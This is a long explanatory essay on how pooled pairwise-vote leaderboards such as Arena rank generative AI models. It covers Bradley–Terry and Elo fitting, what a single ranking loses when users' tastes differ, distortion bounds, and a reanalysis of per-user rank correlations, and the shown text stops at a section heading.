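# One quality ranking for users with different tastes: what it loses, and how personalised evaluation responds

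## How many people's judgments become one ranking

Generative AI systems produce text, images, speech and video on request, and much of this output, such as a poem or a picture of a harbour, has no correct answer to check it against. So the people who compare these systems mostly show users two outputs for the same request and ask which they prefer. With enough of these choices, a statistical model can give every system a score. Sorting the systems by score produces a pooled ranking, a single order based on all users' judgments.

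The best-known pooled ranking belongs to Arena, a public website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. By 22 November 2026, it had gathered 9,241,799 votes on text answers alone, covering 427 models (Arena, 2026).

### One vote, from prompt to leaderboard

When someone asks Arena for help with, say, a letter to a landlord, two unnamed models answer side by side. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the user then decides which answer "best fits your needs", so the vote is about this user and this letter. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the reveal don't count, and neither do votes in the separate mode where users pick the two models themselves.

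Arena then filters the votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since July 2025 it has thinned out the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and dropped conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%). Since September 2025 it has also removed users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous, on the ground that their votes are arbitrary. The changelog doesn't specify the test, which matters because a user with unusual taste could look much like one clicking at random.

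The landlord vote then goes into a single calculation with all the other votes that were kept. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo update

That calculation uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor one number, its strength, and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two strengths. If a and b are the strengths of models A and B on the scale familiar from chess, then

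P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Jiang, Ku and colleagues, in *GenAI Arena*, give the example of a model rated 1200 facing one rated 1100. The formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64, so the stronger model should win about 64 comparisons in 100. Two models rated 700 and 600 would have the same odds, because the formula depends only on the difference between the ratings.

Nobody observes the strengths directly. The fit searches for the set of strengths that makes the whole record of votes as probable as possible. Arena also corrects for the fact that some pairs of models meet more often than others. As Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, set it out, the fit maximises

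the sum over all votes of (1/q) × log P(winner beats loser)

where q is the probability that the site would draw that particular pair. The weights put all pairs on an equal footing, and this has a handy consequence. When every pair counts equally, the Bradley–Terry order is the same as the order of average win rates. Leaving aside the corrections for style described below, then, a pooled ranking lists models by the share of votes they would win against the rest of the field.

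The Elo system, which comes from chess, uses the same curve but no joint fit. Every competitor begins at a common rating, often 1000, and after each vote its rating moves:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), E is the chance of winning according to the formula above, and K sets how much one result can change a rating. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) uses K = 32, so the model at 1200 gains about 11.5 points if it beats the one at 1100 and drops about 20.5 if it loses.

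Unfortunately, the order of the votes affects the result. If two new models, A and B, both start at 1000 and A wins the first vote, A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. A is now the slight favourite, so if B wins the second vote, A loses 17.5 points and finishes at 998.5, behind B at 1001.5. If the same votes came in the opposite order, A would finish ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the two models equal strengths in either order because each has won once.

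Whether this is a defect depends on the competitors. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that a step-by-step score never settles but does adapt when conditions change, whereas a joint fit settles on the true strengths if there are any. Chess players improve between tournaments. A released model mostly stays as it is, and so the research group LMSYS, which then ran the site, dropped Elo for Bradley–Terry in December 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave the reasons as much more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals. (People still call Arena's scores "Elo scores". They aren't.)

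A study described by the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley–Terry was accurate only when all models had similar numbers of comparisons. The researchers warned that a new model could otherwise look stronger than it is, and they preferred Glicko, a rating system common in e-sports. Arena's weights partly correct for uneven numbers of comparisons, but they can't supply the votes that a new model has not yet received, and Arena acknowledges that the weights widen the confidence intervals.

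### Reading the leaderboard

On 18 November 2026 the top three rows of Arena's text leaderboard looked like this:

| Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |

The ± marks the confidence interval, the range of plausible scores given the votes. The rank spread converts this into a range of possible ranks. Arena computes a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Gemini 4 Carbon's interval runs from 1516 to 1536, and only two other models reach past 1516, so it could be first, second or third. The spreads get very wide lower down the ranking. The model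 in 24th place, with 3,995 votes, could rank anywhere from 9th to 50th.

The gaps are also smaller than they look. Four days later, first place led fifteenth by 34 points, which by the formula means it would win about 55 of every 100 votes between the two.

Voters tend to reward longer and more heavily formatted answers, so LMSYS (2024) added terms to the fit for answer length, headers, bold text and lists. The fit estimates how much each of these helps an answer to win and removes that effect from the model's score. In May 2026 Arena added similar terms for a bias towards the left-hand answer and for an advantage to models from the same company as the model in the earlier turns of the conversation. Each term is a single number for all voters, so if half of them strongly like long answers and half strongly dislike them, the estimated effect of length will be roughly zero.

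### Images, video and speech

The formulas take only wins and losses as input, so they work for images as well as text. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues ran a similar arena for image generation, image editing and video. Users saw two anonymous outputs for a prompt and voted for left, right, tie or "both are bad". Jiang and colleagues also chose Bradley–Terry over plain Elo because Elo scores depend on the order of the votes. Bradley–Terry does not allow for ties, so they duplicated every vote and counted half of the ties as wins for each side. They had only about 9,000 votes across all three tasks, so their intervals were wide. The top two image models scored 1122 and 1114, and the runner-up's interval extended more than 40 points each way.

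Arena now runs leaderboards for both generating and editing images and video. LMArena published the code behind its leaderboards as an open-source package, which has the same Bradley–Terry fit at its core. For synthetic speech, TTS Arena's *Ranking* describes a fit over the entire history of votes, with models ordered by the lower end of their intervals. This is a cautious choice that ranks models with few votes lower.

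Rankings can differ in who votes, though. Arena's video comparisons used to run on the chat service Discord, where people could vote on clips that others had requested. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt votes. Other people can judge which clip looks better, but they don't know which one that person wanted.

### Evaluators that stand in for voters

Human votes take time to collect, so developers train *reward models*, which learn from preference data to predict which output people will prefer. Since 30 July 2026, the date in its *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena has used its own reward model to give new models a provisional score within an hour. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as the response's score. Arena converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that one beats the other. This is the Bradley–Terry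 formula again, in different units and applied to single responses instead of whole models. Arena then adds the artificial votes to the human ones and runs the usual fit.

Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 between the provisional scores and the later human ones. Rank correlation measures how similarly two rankings order the same items, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for the same order, with values near 0 when the two are unrelated. Spearman's version, a common choice, is

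ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

for n items without ties. Swap the top two of ten models and ρ is still 0.99, so a very high figure leaves room for changes at the top. More to the point, 0.98 is agreement with the pooled ranking. It tells us little about whether the reward model can predict what a particular person likes. Arena itself notes that "different users value different qualities", and lists this among the ambiguities in its training data. The score remains one number per response all the same.

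A *judge model* is an ordinary language or multimodal model prompted to score an output or compare two, and it needs no special training on votes. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on generated images and found comparison clearly better. One small open model, Qwen3-VL 8B, matched the human choice 49.1% of the time when it scored images one by one and 60.5% when it compared two. When they turned comparisons of edited images into Elo ratings, the resulting order correlated at 0.86 with Arena's, against 0.36 for one-by-one scores. The judge received the request and the images but no information about the user, so a judge of this sort picks the same winner in each pair for everyone.

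All of these methods produce an *average-user score*, a quality score that ignores who the user is, either because it averages over people or because the judge knows nothing about the user. The alternative is to give the evaluator a *user profile* and ask for a quality score specific to that user. A profile is explicit information about one user, such as stated preferences, traits, behaviour or past choices.

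### Taste, task and noise

According to Haghtalab and colleagues, the average-user approach assumes that each model has one hidden quality, and that its chance of winning depends on the gap in quality "independently of the identity of the user". However, real votes on the same two models do differ, and they can do so for quite different reasons.

*Taste* means that people value different things. Suppose two tenants send the same request for a letter to the landlord and see the same two drafts. One picks the blunt draft and the other picks the polite one, and each would make the same choice again a week later.

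*Task* means that people ask for different things. One user wants a bug fixed and another wants a wedding toast. If model A is better at code and model B is better at toasts, the two users will vote for different models, even though they might agree completely if they judged the same responses.

*Noise* is chance variation in individual votes. A user who finds two drafts about equally good might pick the left one today and the right one tomorrow.

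Taste and task are real differences between users because they persist when the same people vote again. Noise would cause disagreement even if all users were identical. Suppose every user had the same 55% chance of preferring the first-placed model to the fifteenth. Two users voting once each would still disagree 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% of the time, so conflicting votes are weak evidence of differing tastes. Detecting taste requires several votes from the same person, ideally on the same requests as other people. Gârbacea and colleagues took a step in this direction by ranking models separately for 115 active Arena users, whose rankings were often very different from the pooled one.

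Differences in taste are easy to confuse with differences in task. Gârbacea and colleagues illustrate differing preferences with a software developer who likes concise, technical answers and a creative writer who likes elaborate ones, but those two people are also asking for different things. Haghtalab and colleagues combine taste and task into a single hidden "type" of user, which is fine for their mathematics. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to fix the problem, because the task is usually visible in the prompt. Arena already offers separate rankings for prompts from fields such as law, medicine and mathematics, according to its guide to the filters (Arena, 2026), but sorting by taste requires knowing something about the person.

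### What a pooled ranking is good for

If all you know about a user is that they resemble Arena's voters and ask similar things, the model with the highest average win rate is a sensible default. A company that must pick one model for a mix of customers is in roughly this position.

Pooled scores also track progress well. OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 1288 on the leaderboard of 18 November 2026, 238 points below the leader. The formula predicts that it would lose about four in five comparisons with the leader. The two have probably never been compared directly, but the joint fit connects them through the models that came in between, and a difference that large is hard to attribute to taste or noise.

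Pooling votes works when people agree on what counts as better. If one answer to a medical question is right and the other wrong, taste hardly matters, and many votes will cancel out individual mistakes, provided the voters can tell which answer is right. Often they can't, which may be why Arena introduced a second ranking in July 2026 that takes factual accuracy into account along with preference. In the documentation for its own arena software, NVIDIA recommends votes for subjective questions, such as which video looks more plausible, and a direct metric wherever a true answer exists. That advice is sound, but following it means using pooled votes mostly for subjective questions, where tastes are most likely to differ.

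## What a single ranking cannot show

When tastes differ, adding up the votes throws information away, starting with who disagrees with whom. Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate this with six models, a to f, and two made-up populations:

| Population | Share of users | Order of the models, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 60% | abcdef |
| | 40% | fedcba |
| Ten groups | 10% each | abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

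With two camps, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet gets 60% of the votes in every pair. The same is true with the ten groups, because in each of the fifteen pairs, six of the ten groups prefer the earlier model. Any method that uses only these percentages must produce the same ranking for both populations. The Bradley–Terry fit puts a first and f last in both.

Now suppose that users try the top three models and keep the one they like best. Among the ten groups this works for everyone, because a is the favourite of half the users, b of 30% and c of 20%. Among the two camps, 40% of users end up trying the three models they like least. Their favourite is f, in last place. (In the population with ten groups f also comes last, and there every single user puts it fourth.)

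The missing information is how each person's votes go together. If each user compares a with b and then e with f, everyone in the two camps who picks a also picks e, and everyone who picks b also picks f. In the ten groups, 60% of users give a mixed answer, such as a and f. We could therefore tell the populations apart from two votes per person, if we recorded who cast each vote.

The example gives each user one fixed order, but Haghtalab and colleagues acknowledge that actual preferences may vary with the prompt and with chance differences in a model's responses. Identifying a user's tastes despite this variation would take more votes per person, and these are scarce. Aiyer and Shao (2026) note in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that the Chatbot Arena data of January 2024 held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three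 each.

The percentages also don't show whether the disagreement comes from taste, task or noise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows formally that anonymous two-way votes can't separate lasting differences between people from forced choices by people with no real preference, even with a better estimator. A tie button recovers some of this information, but it is lost again if the fit counts half of the ties as wins for each side, as Jiang and colleagues did.

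### How much people care

A vote shows which of two answers someone prefers and leaves out by how much. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in which users value three models on a scale from 0 to 10 and always vote for the one they value more:

| | Concise | Middling | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of users | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Value to 40% of users | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 50% | 40% |
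| Mean value | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 |

The votes rank the concise model first, the middling one second and the thorough one last. The mean values reverse this order. The rankings differ because the votes count the majority's mild preference for the concise model and the minority's strong dislike of it as equally strong.

The mean value is 6.4 if everyone uses the top-ranked model and 10 if each user gets their own favourite. Half of this 3.6 gap comes from choosing by votes, since the best single model would have given 8.2. The other half comes from giving everyone the same model, so a better voting rule cannot recover it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a starker case. Two equally common types of user prefer different responses, and each type values its favourite at 1 and the other at 0. Either response, or any random mixture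 of the two, has a mean value of 0.5, but giving each type its favourite yields 1.

Averaging the scores assumes that one person's 10 is worth as much as another's. If the minority in the table really meant 7, 9 and 10, the means would be 8.8, 8.4 and 8.2, and the concise model would rank first again with no votes changed. To justify averaging, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Roughly, if individual and social preferences are both rational under risk, and social preferences respect any preference that everyone shares, then social values must be a weighted sum of individual values. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so somebody still has to decide how much each person's scale counts.

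*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a different argument for averaging. Votes can at best reveal how much more a person values one option than another, not how much they value either. A rule such as "do the best for the worst-off user" would therefore give different answers depending on where we set the zero on each person's scale. Under mild assumptions, only a weighted sum avoids this problem, and equal weights are the natural default. Shirali and colleagues add that the choice is social as well as technical, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

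The figure of 10 for personal favourites is much easier to justify, because each user gets what they like most and nobody could do better on any scale.

### What the score measures

The Bradley–Terry model implies that odds multiply. If a beats b 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If b beats c with the same odds, then a must beat c with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. If each model down to f beats the next with these odds, Bradley–Terry predicts that a wins 88% of the votes against f. In the six-model example, the higher-ranked model actually wins 60% of the votes in every pair, so no set of strengths can reproduce the votes. The best fit gives about 53% for neighbours in the ranking and 66% for a against f, and is roughly right only for models three places apart.

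A Bradley–Terry model is misspecified when the data don't have the form it assumes, and mixed tastes are enough to cause this. Shirali and colleagues prove that even if every individual user follows a Bradley–Terry model, no single Bradley–Terry model can in general represent the mixture. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the model is appropriate exactly when each output can be given one positive number so that the odds in every comparison equal the ratio of the two outputs' numbers. Otherwise, fitting gives the Bradley–Terry model closest to the votes, with closeness averaged over the pairs in the data. The scores therefore depend on which pairs people compared, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also proves.

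A Bradley–Terry model can fit the data perfectly even when users disagree. If the two camps are the same size, every pair of models ends in a draw, and six equal strengths reproduce that result exactly. The leaderboard would show six models tied, even though every user sees a large difference between the best and the worst.

If the score isn't a shared quality, what is it? Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that its order still follows average win rates when tastes are mixed, as long as all pairs count equally and votes are plentiful. This is because the best-fitting strengths satisfy one equation for each model:

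sum of its predicted win rates against all rivals = sum of its actual win rates against all rivals

A model's predicted wins rise with its strength, so a model with higher strength must also have a higher average win rate. This holds even when voters have different tastes. Average win rate is in effect the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. A ranking that pools these voters' preferences is therefore the outcome of a Borda election.

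Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when users vote without noise, a model's Borda count is the average of its percentiles in the users' own rankings. This explains the concise model's result. The minority ranks it last whether they value it at 1 or at 7, so their strong dislike counts no more than a mild one would.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. Most of the customers who give feedback come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The company trains a reward model on the feedback and then trains the chatbot to score well on it, so the chatbot mentions the grant less. Most users gain a little, but poorer students miss information they need to work out how to afford college. A rule that discounts strong feelings still has some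 merit because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also say, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit can misorder two options even if, in every pair, the majority picks the option with the higher mean value. This can happen when one option narrowly loses to another but collects more wins against the rest of the field. The trouble therefore isn't limited to cases where a majority outvotes a minority that cares more.

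The mix of responses being compared therefore matters, and Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a small change to it reverses the result. Two equally large groups judge responses A, B and C. One group values them at 6, 1 and 4 and the other at 3, 9 and 4, so B has the highest mean (5, against 4.5 for A and 4 for C). A and B almost tie when compared directly, but A gets 57% of the votes against C, while B gets 52%. Raising C's share of the responses drawn for comparison from 2% to 4% changes the top-ranked response from B to A, even though neither group's tastes have changed.

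Arena's weights correct for how often the site draws each pair of models, but not for which models are on the list. If users' tastes differ, adding a batch of new models could reverse the order of two older ones even though no user's preference between them has changed.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often this happens with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different political groups valued each answer, then varied the mix of alternatives. This could change the Borda order for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). I wouldn't apply these percentages to AI models, since they come from survey answers, but the effect seems not to be rare, even though it doesn't occur in most cases.

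The bias can go either way. In the concise example, votes favour a model that divides people. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third mildly prefers medium length. Short and long summaries tie for the highest mean value, but medium ones beat each of them with just over 50% of the vote.

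### How large the loss can be

In the concise example, users always choose the model they value more. Real voters sometimes choose the other one, and they do so more often when the difference in value is small, so their votes carry information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose each extra point of value multiplies a user's odds of choosing a model by 1.35. Majority users, who value concise at 10 and middling at 8, then choose concise over middling 65% of the time. Minority users, who value them at 1 and 8, choose concise only 11% of the time. Across all users, concise gets 43% of the votes and loses. The other pairs work the same way, and the pooled order becomes thorough, middling, concise, which matches the order of the mean values.

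It stops doing so once people are sure. Someone who is 99% certain and someone who is 99.99% certain cast practically the same votes, however different their feelings. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much value this can cost. They put values on a scale from 0 to 1 and let each user follow a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of picking x over y are e^(β × (value of x − value of y)). The number β sets how decisively people vote. Gölz and colleagues then define a voting rule's *distortion* as

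mean value of the best single option / mean value of the option that the rule picks

for the worst possible population and an unlimited number of voters. A distortion of 1 means that the rule loses nothing, and 2 means that it can lose half the value.

If each user votes once and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Ranking by average win rate, as the Bradley–Terry fit does, has a strictly worse guarantee than this, but its distortion never exceeds the square of the expression. For a few values of β the limits are:

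| β | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee of any rule | Upper limit for average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The possible loss is therefore small when voters are hesitant and large when they are decisive. For high β, the distortion of average win rate is at least about β, twice the best guarantee. A rule called maximal lotteries achieves the best guarantee, but it is an awkward basis for a leaderboard because it picks at random from a mix of options that no other mix beats on average.

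The proof uses a population with two groups of users and sets β to 5. About 20% of users value one special model at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special model at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority strongly prefers the special model and the majority only slightly prefers the others, so the votes split 50 to 50 for every pair of models. The special model has a mean value of 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others, but no rule can identify it from the votes, even with infinitely many voters.

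Gölz and colleagues apply their bounds to Chatbot Arena. They treat a random user with a random prompt as one voter, so differences in taste and task both count. In the worst case, the top-ranked model could be about β times less valuable on average than some other model on the list, though this is not an estimate of Arena's actual loss. They warn that the loss could be unlimited if a site compares some pairs of models far more often than others, but Arena's equal weighting of pairs should rule this out.

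Aouad and colleagues examine which users lose influence. They assume that values depend linearly on features of the outputs and that the differences between compared outputs follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, the pooled fit is a weighted average of users' tastes. Each user's weight is the typical variance of their votes, p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the first output. This variance is 0.25 when a user is equally likely to pick either output and about 0.01 when they have a 99% chance of picking one of them. In the paper's simplest example, 70% of users prefer one option by one point and 30% prefer the other by a much larger margin. The first option gets at least 51% of the votes however large that margin is.

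Collecting more votes doesn't help a rule that ignores who cast them. Gölz and colleagues show that average win rate can't beat the same limit however many comparisons each user makes. But if the same person compares the same two models on the same task several times, the share of wins indicates roughly how strongly that person feels. Aiyer and Shao study how many repeats it takes to recover the ranking by mean value. Let Δ be the smallest gap in mean value between two models. The obvious method, estimating each person's values and averaging them, can need a number of repeats that grows like 1/Δ². Better methods need only about log(1/Δ), and no method can improve on that rate. One of them varies the number of repeats at random, and in simulations it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task.

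The theory requires a known β and repeated answers that are independent of each other, but a person who remembers their last answer will probably give it again.

### When pooling loses little

Most of the examples so far were designed to make pooled rankings fail, so they are a poor guide to how pooling usually performs. If all users share the same order, the pooled ranking recovers it, even when some care more than others and everyone votes with some noise. Of any two models, each user is then more likely to choose the better one against any given rival, so it has the higher average win rate. It also has the higher mean value. If users share only a favourite, the pooled ranking still puts that model first. For a method in the family of maximal lotteries, Brodkey and colleagues similarly prove that the loss within a group shrinks towards zero as its members come to share a favourite.

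Even real disagreement can be harmless if it is balanced. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled order matches the order of mean values if users' departures from the mean are independent across models and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for each. Aouad and colleagues show that symmetry, meaning that departures above and below the mean mirror each other, is enough for the majority in each pair to favour the model with the higher mean value. The usual fit can still go wrong under symmetry because it also uses the size of each majority, so they propose a "sign estimator" that uses only which side won. They tested it on simulated personas calibrated to real people, without assuming symmetry. The usual fit, which ignores differences between people, disagreed with the population's average preference in 12% of comparisons, and the sign estimator in 8%.

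However, symmetry is unlikely to hold in the cases that matter most. It fails whenever many people mildly like something that a few strongly dislike, as with the concise model, or when a few people badly need something that the rest find slightly annoying, as with the Pell Grant. It is also doubtful that users share an order, at least on Arena, where Gârbacea and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.04 between individual users' Bradley–Terry rankings and the pooled one, although rankings from so few votes are bound to be noisy.

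Coffee ratings give some idea of how much is lost when people's tastes differ. Brodkey and colleagues took real people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and checked the results against ratings they had held back. When everyone got the same lottery over coffees, chosen by a method equivalent to maximal lotteries, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that group's best coffee would have been worth 28% more to its members than the lottery. When the choice could depend on group membership, the figure fell to 1.08.

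Sometimes a company needs a single default, for instance because it can't tell its customers apart. Shirali and colleagues add cases where a broadly accepted idea of truth or safety should take priority over individual preference. In such cases it makes no sense to blame the ranking for failing to give everyone their favourite. In the concise example, the need for a single default excuses the gap between 8.2 and 10 but not the gap between 6.4 and 8.2, because the company could have chosen the thorough model for everyone and the votes favoured the concise one.

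People who use a leaderboard to choose a model for themselves don't need a common default. For a user in the 40%, the top-ranked model is worth 1 and the bottom-ranked one is worth 10, but they can't tell from the ranking that they belong to that group.

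## How far individual users depart from the leaderboard

So some users may prefer the models at the bottom of the leaderboard to those at the top. To find out how many real users do, one can rank the models separately for each person and compare the results with the pooled ranking, as Gârbacea and colleagues did with early votes from Chatbot Arena.

In July 2023 LMSYS released 33,000 conversations with their votes, collected between April and June, and gave each voter an anonymised ID. Of the 13,383 voters, only 115 had voted at least 25 times. Those 115 wrote an average of 59 different prompts each, ranging from 25 to 380. The analysis covered only English. According to LMSYS's public description of the dataset, *chatbot_arena_conversations*, the votes came from about 13,000 unique IP addresses, so a "user" here could be a household or an office.

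Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the 20 models for each user, once with Elo and once with Bradley–Terry, using only that user's votes. They then computed the rank correlation with the pooled ranking over the models the user had met:

| | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Median | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Lowest and highest | −0.32 and 0.90 | −0.55 and 0.75 |
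| Users below 0.5 | 80 of 115 | 108 of 115 |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 43% | 10% |

According to the Bradley–Terry figures, the leaderboard does not help predict a typical user's preferences. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single global leaderboard is "actively misleading for model selection". *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, cites their figures as evidence that human rankings depend heavily on who votes.

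### How much agreement chance allows

A user's ranking can differ from the pooled one because the user wants something different, or because 59 votes are too few to show what the user wants. To see how much the shortage of votes could explain, we can imagine a user whose true chance of preferring each model is the same as everyone else's. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimated from the data.

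Each vote involves two models, so 59 votes give 118 appearances, or about six for each of the 20 models. The share of wins in six votes has a standard error of √(0.25/6), or about 0.2. A model that deserves to win half its votes will therefore often win a third or two thirds of them. Now suppose that the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 0.15, which puts most of them between 35% and 65%. The expected correlation between this user's observed win rates and the true ones is

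0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.2²) = 0.6

This is the *noise ceiling*, the best agreement that could be observed given the chance variation in the data. With 25 votes each model appears only two or three times, the standard error rises to 0.32, and the ceiling drops to 0.43. The result also depends on how different the models really are:

| Standard deviation of true win rates | Ceiling with 25 votes | With 59 votes | With 380 votes |
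|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

Most of the 115 users probably cast fewer than the average of 59 votes, because a few very active users raise that average. The mean Elo correlation of 0.43 is therefore within the range we'd expect if all users had the same taste.

Dividing an observed correlation by its ceiling gives a rough estimate of the correlation without noise. For a user with 59 votes, this is 0.43/0.59, or about 0.73, if the true win rates have a standard deviation of 0.15, and about 0.62 if it is 0.20. For a user with 25 votes, the estimates under the same two assumptions are 1.0 and 0.80. These figures are consistent with real differences between users, but they are far above 0.04.

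Even if all users had the same taste, chance would also spread their correlations around the average. With 20 models and an average correlation of about 0.45, the standard deviation would be somewhere near 0.2, so a few negative correlations among 115 users are not surprising. The actual standard deviation was 0.26. Some of the excess comes from users having different numbers of votes, and the rest may reflect real differences in taste.

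The significance tests don't help here because they check whether a correlation is above zero, not how far it falls below the ceiling. With 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant, and a user with ordinary taste and 25 votes would often fall short of that.

### Why Elo and Bradley–Terry disagree

Gârbacea and colleagues think the correlations differ (0.43 for Elo, 0.04 for Bradley–Terry) because Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, whereas Elo's gradual updates average them away. They suggest that the Elo correlation "likely reflects smoothing toward the aggregate", and that users may diverge from one another more than Elo indicates.

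The problem with this reading is that a user's Elo ratings are calculated without any information about the aggregate. Every model starts at 1000, and its rating changes only when that user votes. Elo does smooth the ratings, but towards equality, which would not produce a correlation with the leaderboard, so the agreement of 0.43 has to come from the users' own votes.

A more likely explanation is that the Bradley–Terry fits failed. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that if a model beats every opponent it meets, its estimated strength goes to infinity, because a higher strength always makes that record more probable. They cite Ford's 1957 proof that a unique finite fit exists only if, however you divide the models into two groups, some model in each group has beaten a model in the other.

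Arena's combined votes easily meet this condition, but a single user's votes often won't. Under the same assumptions as before, and ignoring ties, two or three of the 20 models would have won or lost all their votes after the user had voted 59 times, and eight or nine would have after 25. A model that wins all six of its votes against average opponents gets an Elo score of about 1086. It has no finite Bradley–Terry score, so the number the software reports depends on when it stops searching.

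Each Elo update is a small step toward the Bradley–Terry fit, so Elo ratings after a few dozen votes resemble a Bradley–Terry fit stopped before extreme values could develop. Statisticians deliberately get a similar effect by penalising extreme strengths, which, as Fang and colleagues note, guarantees a solution whatever the votes. The formula that Gârbacea and colleagues give for their fit has no such penalty.

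Aiyer and Shao have the same problem in their work on repeated comparisons, where a user may choose one model every time. One of their solutions replaces the logarithm of the odds with the difference between two sums of the form 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, the first with one term per win and the second with one term per loss. Six wins and no losses then give 2.45, or odds of about 12 to 1, instead of infinity.

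Perfect records alone can't explain the fall in rank correlation from 0.43 to 0.04 on the same votes, though. A model that wins all its votes is usually a good one, and rank correlation ignores how far ahead the fit places it. The fall suggests that many fits failed more generally. The data are public, so this could be tested by repeating the analysis with a small penalty.

### Predicting a ranking from someone's prompts

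Chance errors in a person's votes can't be predicted from anything else about that person. So if a user's prompts predict their ranking, the ranking must reflect more than chance.

Gârbacea and colleagues trained neural networks to predict each user's ratings of all 20 models. The inputs were 10 numbers describing the topics of the user's prompts and 768 describing their writing style, such as how blunt it was or how often it left out articles. Compared with a predictor that gives everyone the average ratings of the training users, much as a leaderboard does, the networks reduced the typical error from 0.688 to 0.450 standard deviations for Elo ratings and from 0.510 to 0.450 for Bradley–Terry ratings.

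The Elo result is very strong. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, a 35% reduction means that the prompts explain more than half of the variance in users' ratings. At face value, this would be good evidence that individual rankings are not mostly noise.

But the networks learned from 97 users, and the errors come from the other 18. Gârbacea and colleagues also used those 18 to choose the design of the networks, by searching for the design with the lowest error on them. With so few people, a search over many designs will find some that fit them by luck, and there was no third group to check the winner on. The baseline is a little weak as well, since the mean isn't the best constant guess when the score is average absolute error. (The median is.)

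The baseline for Bradley–Terry is another sign that the fits may be unstable. If ratings were normally distributed, always guessing the mean should produce an error of about 0.80 standard deviations. The baseline's error is 0.51, which tends to happen when a few very large values inflate the standard deviation and most ratings lie close together.

Even if the prediction holds for new users, it would not show that tastes differ. Topic reflects a difference in task rather than taste, because some models may be better at history and others at code. Writing style is harder to classify, because a user who types in fragments may like casual answers or may be giving the models less information.

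### Asking the same person twice

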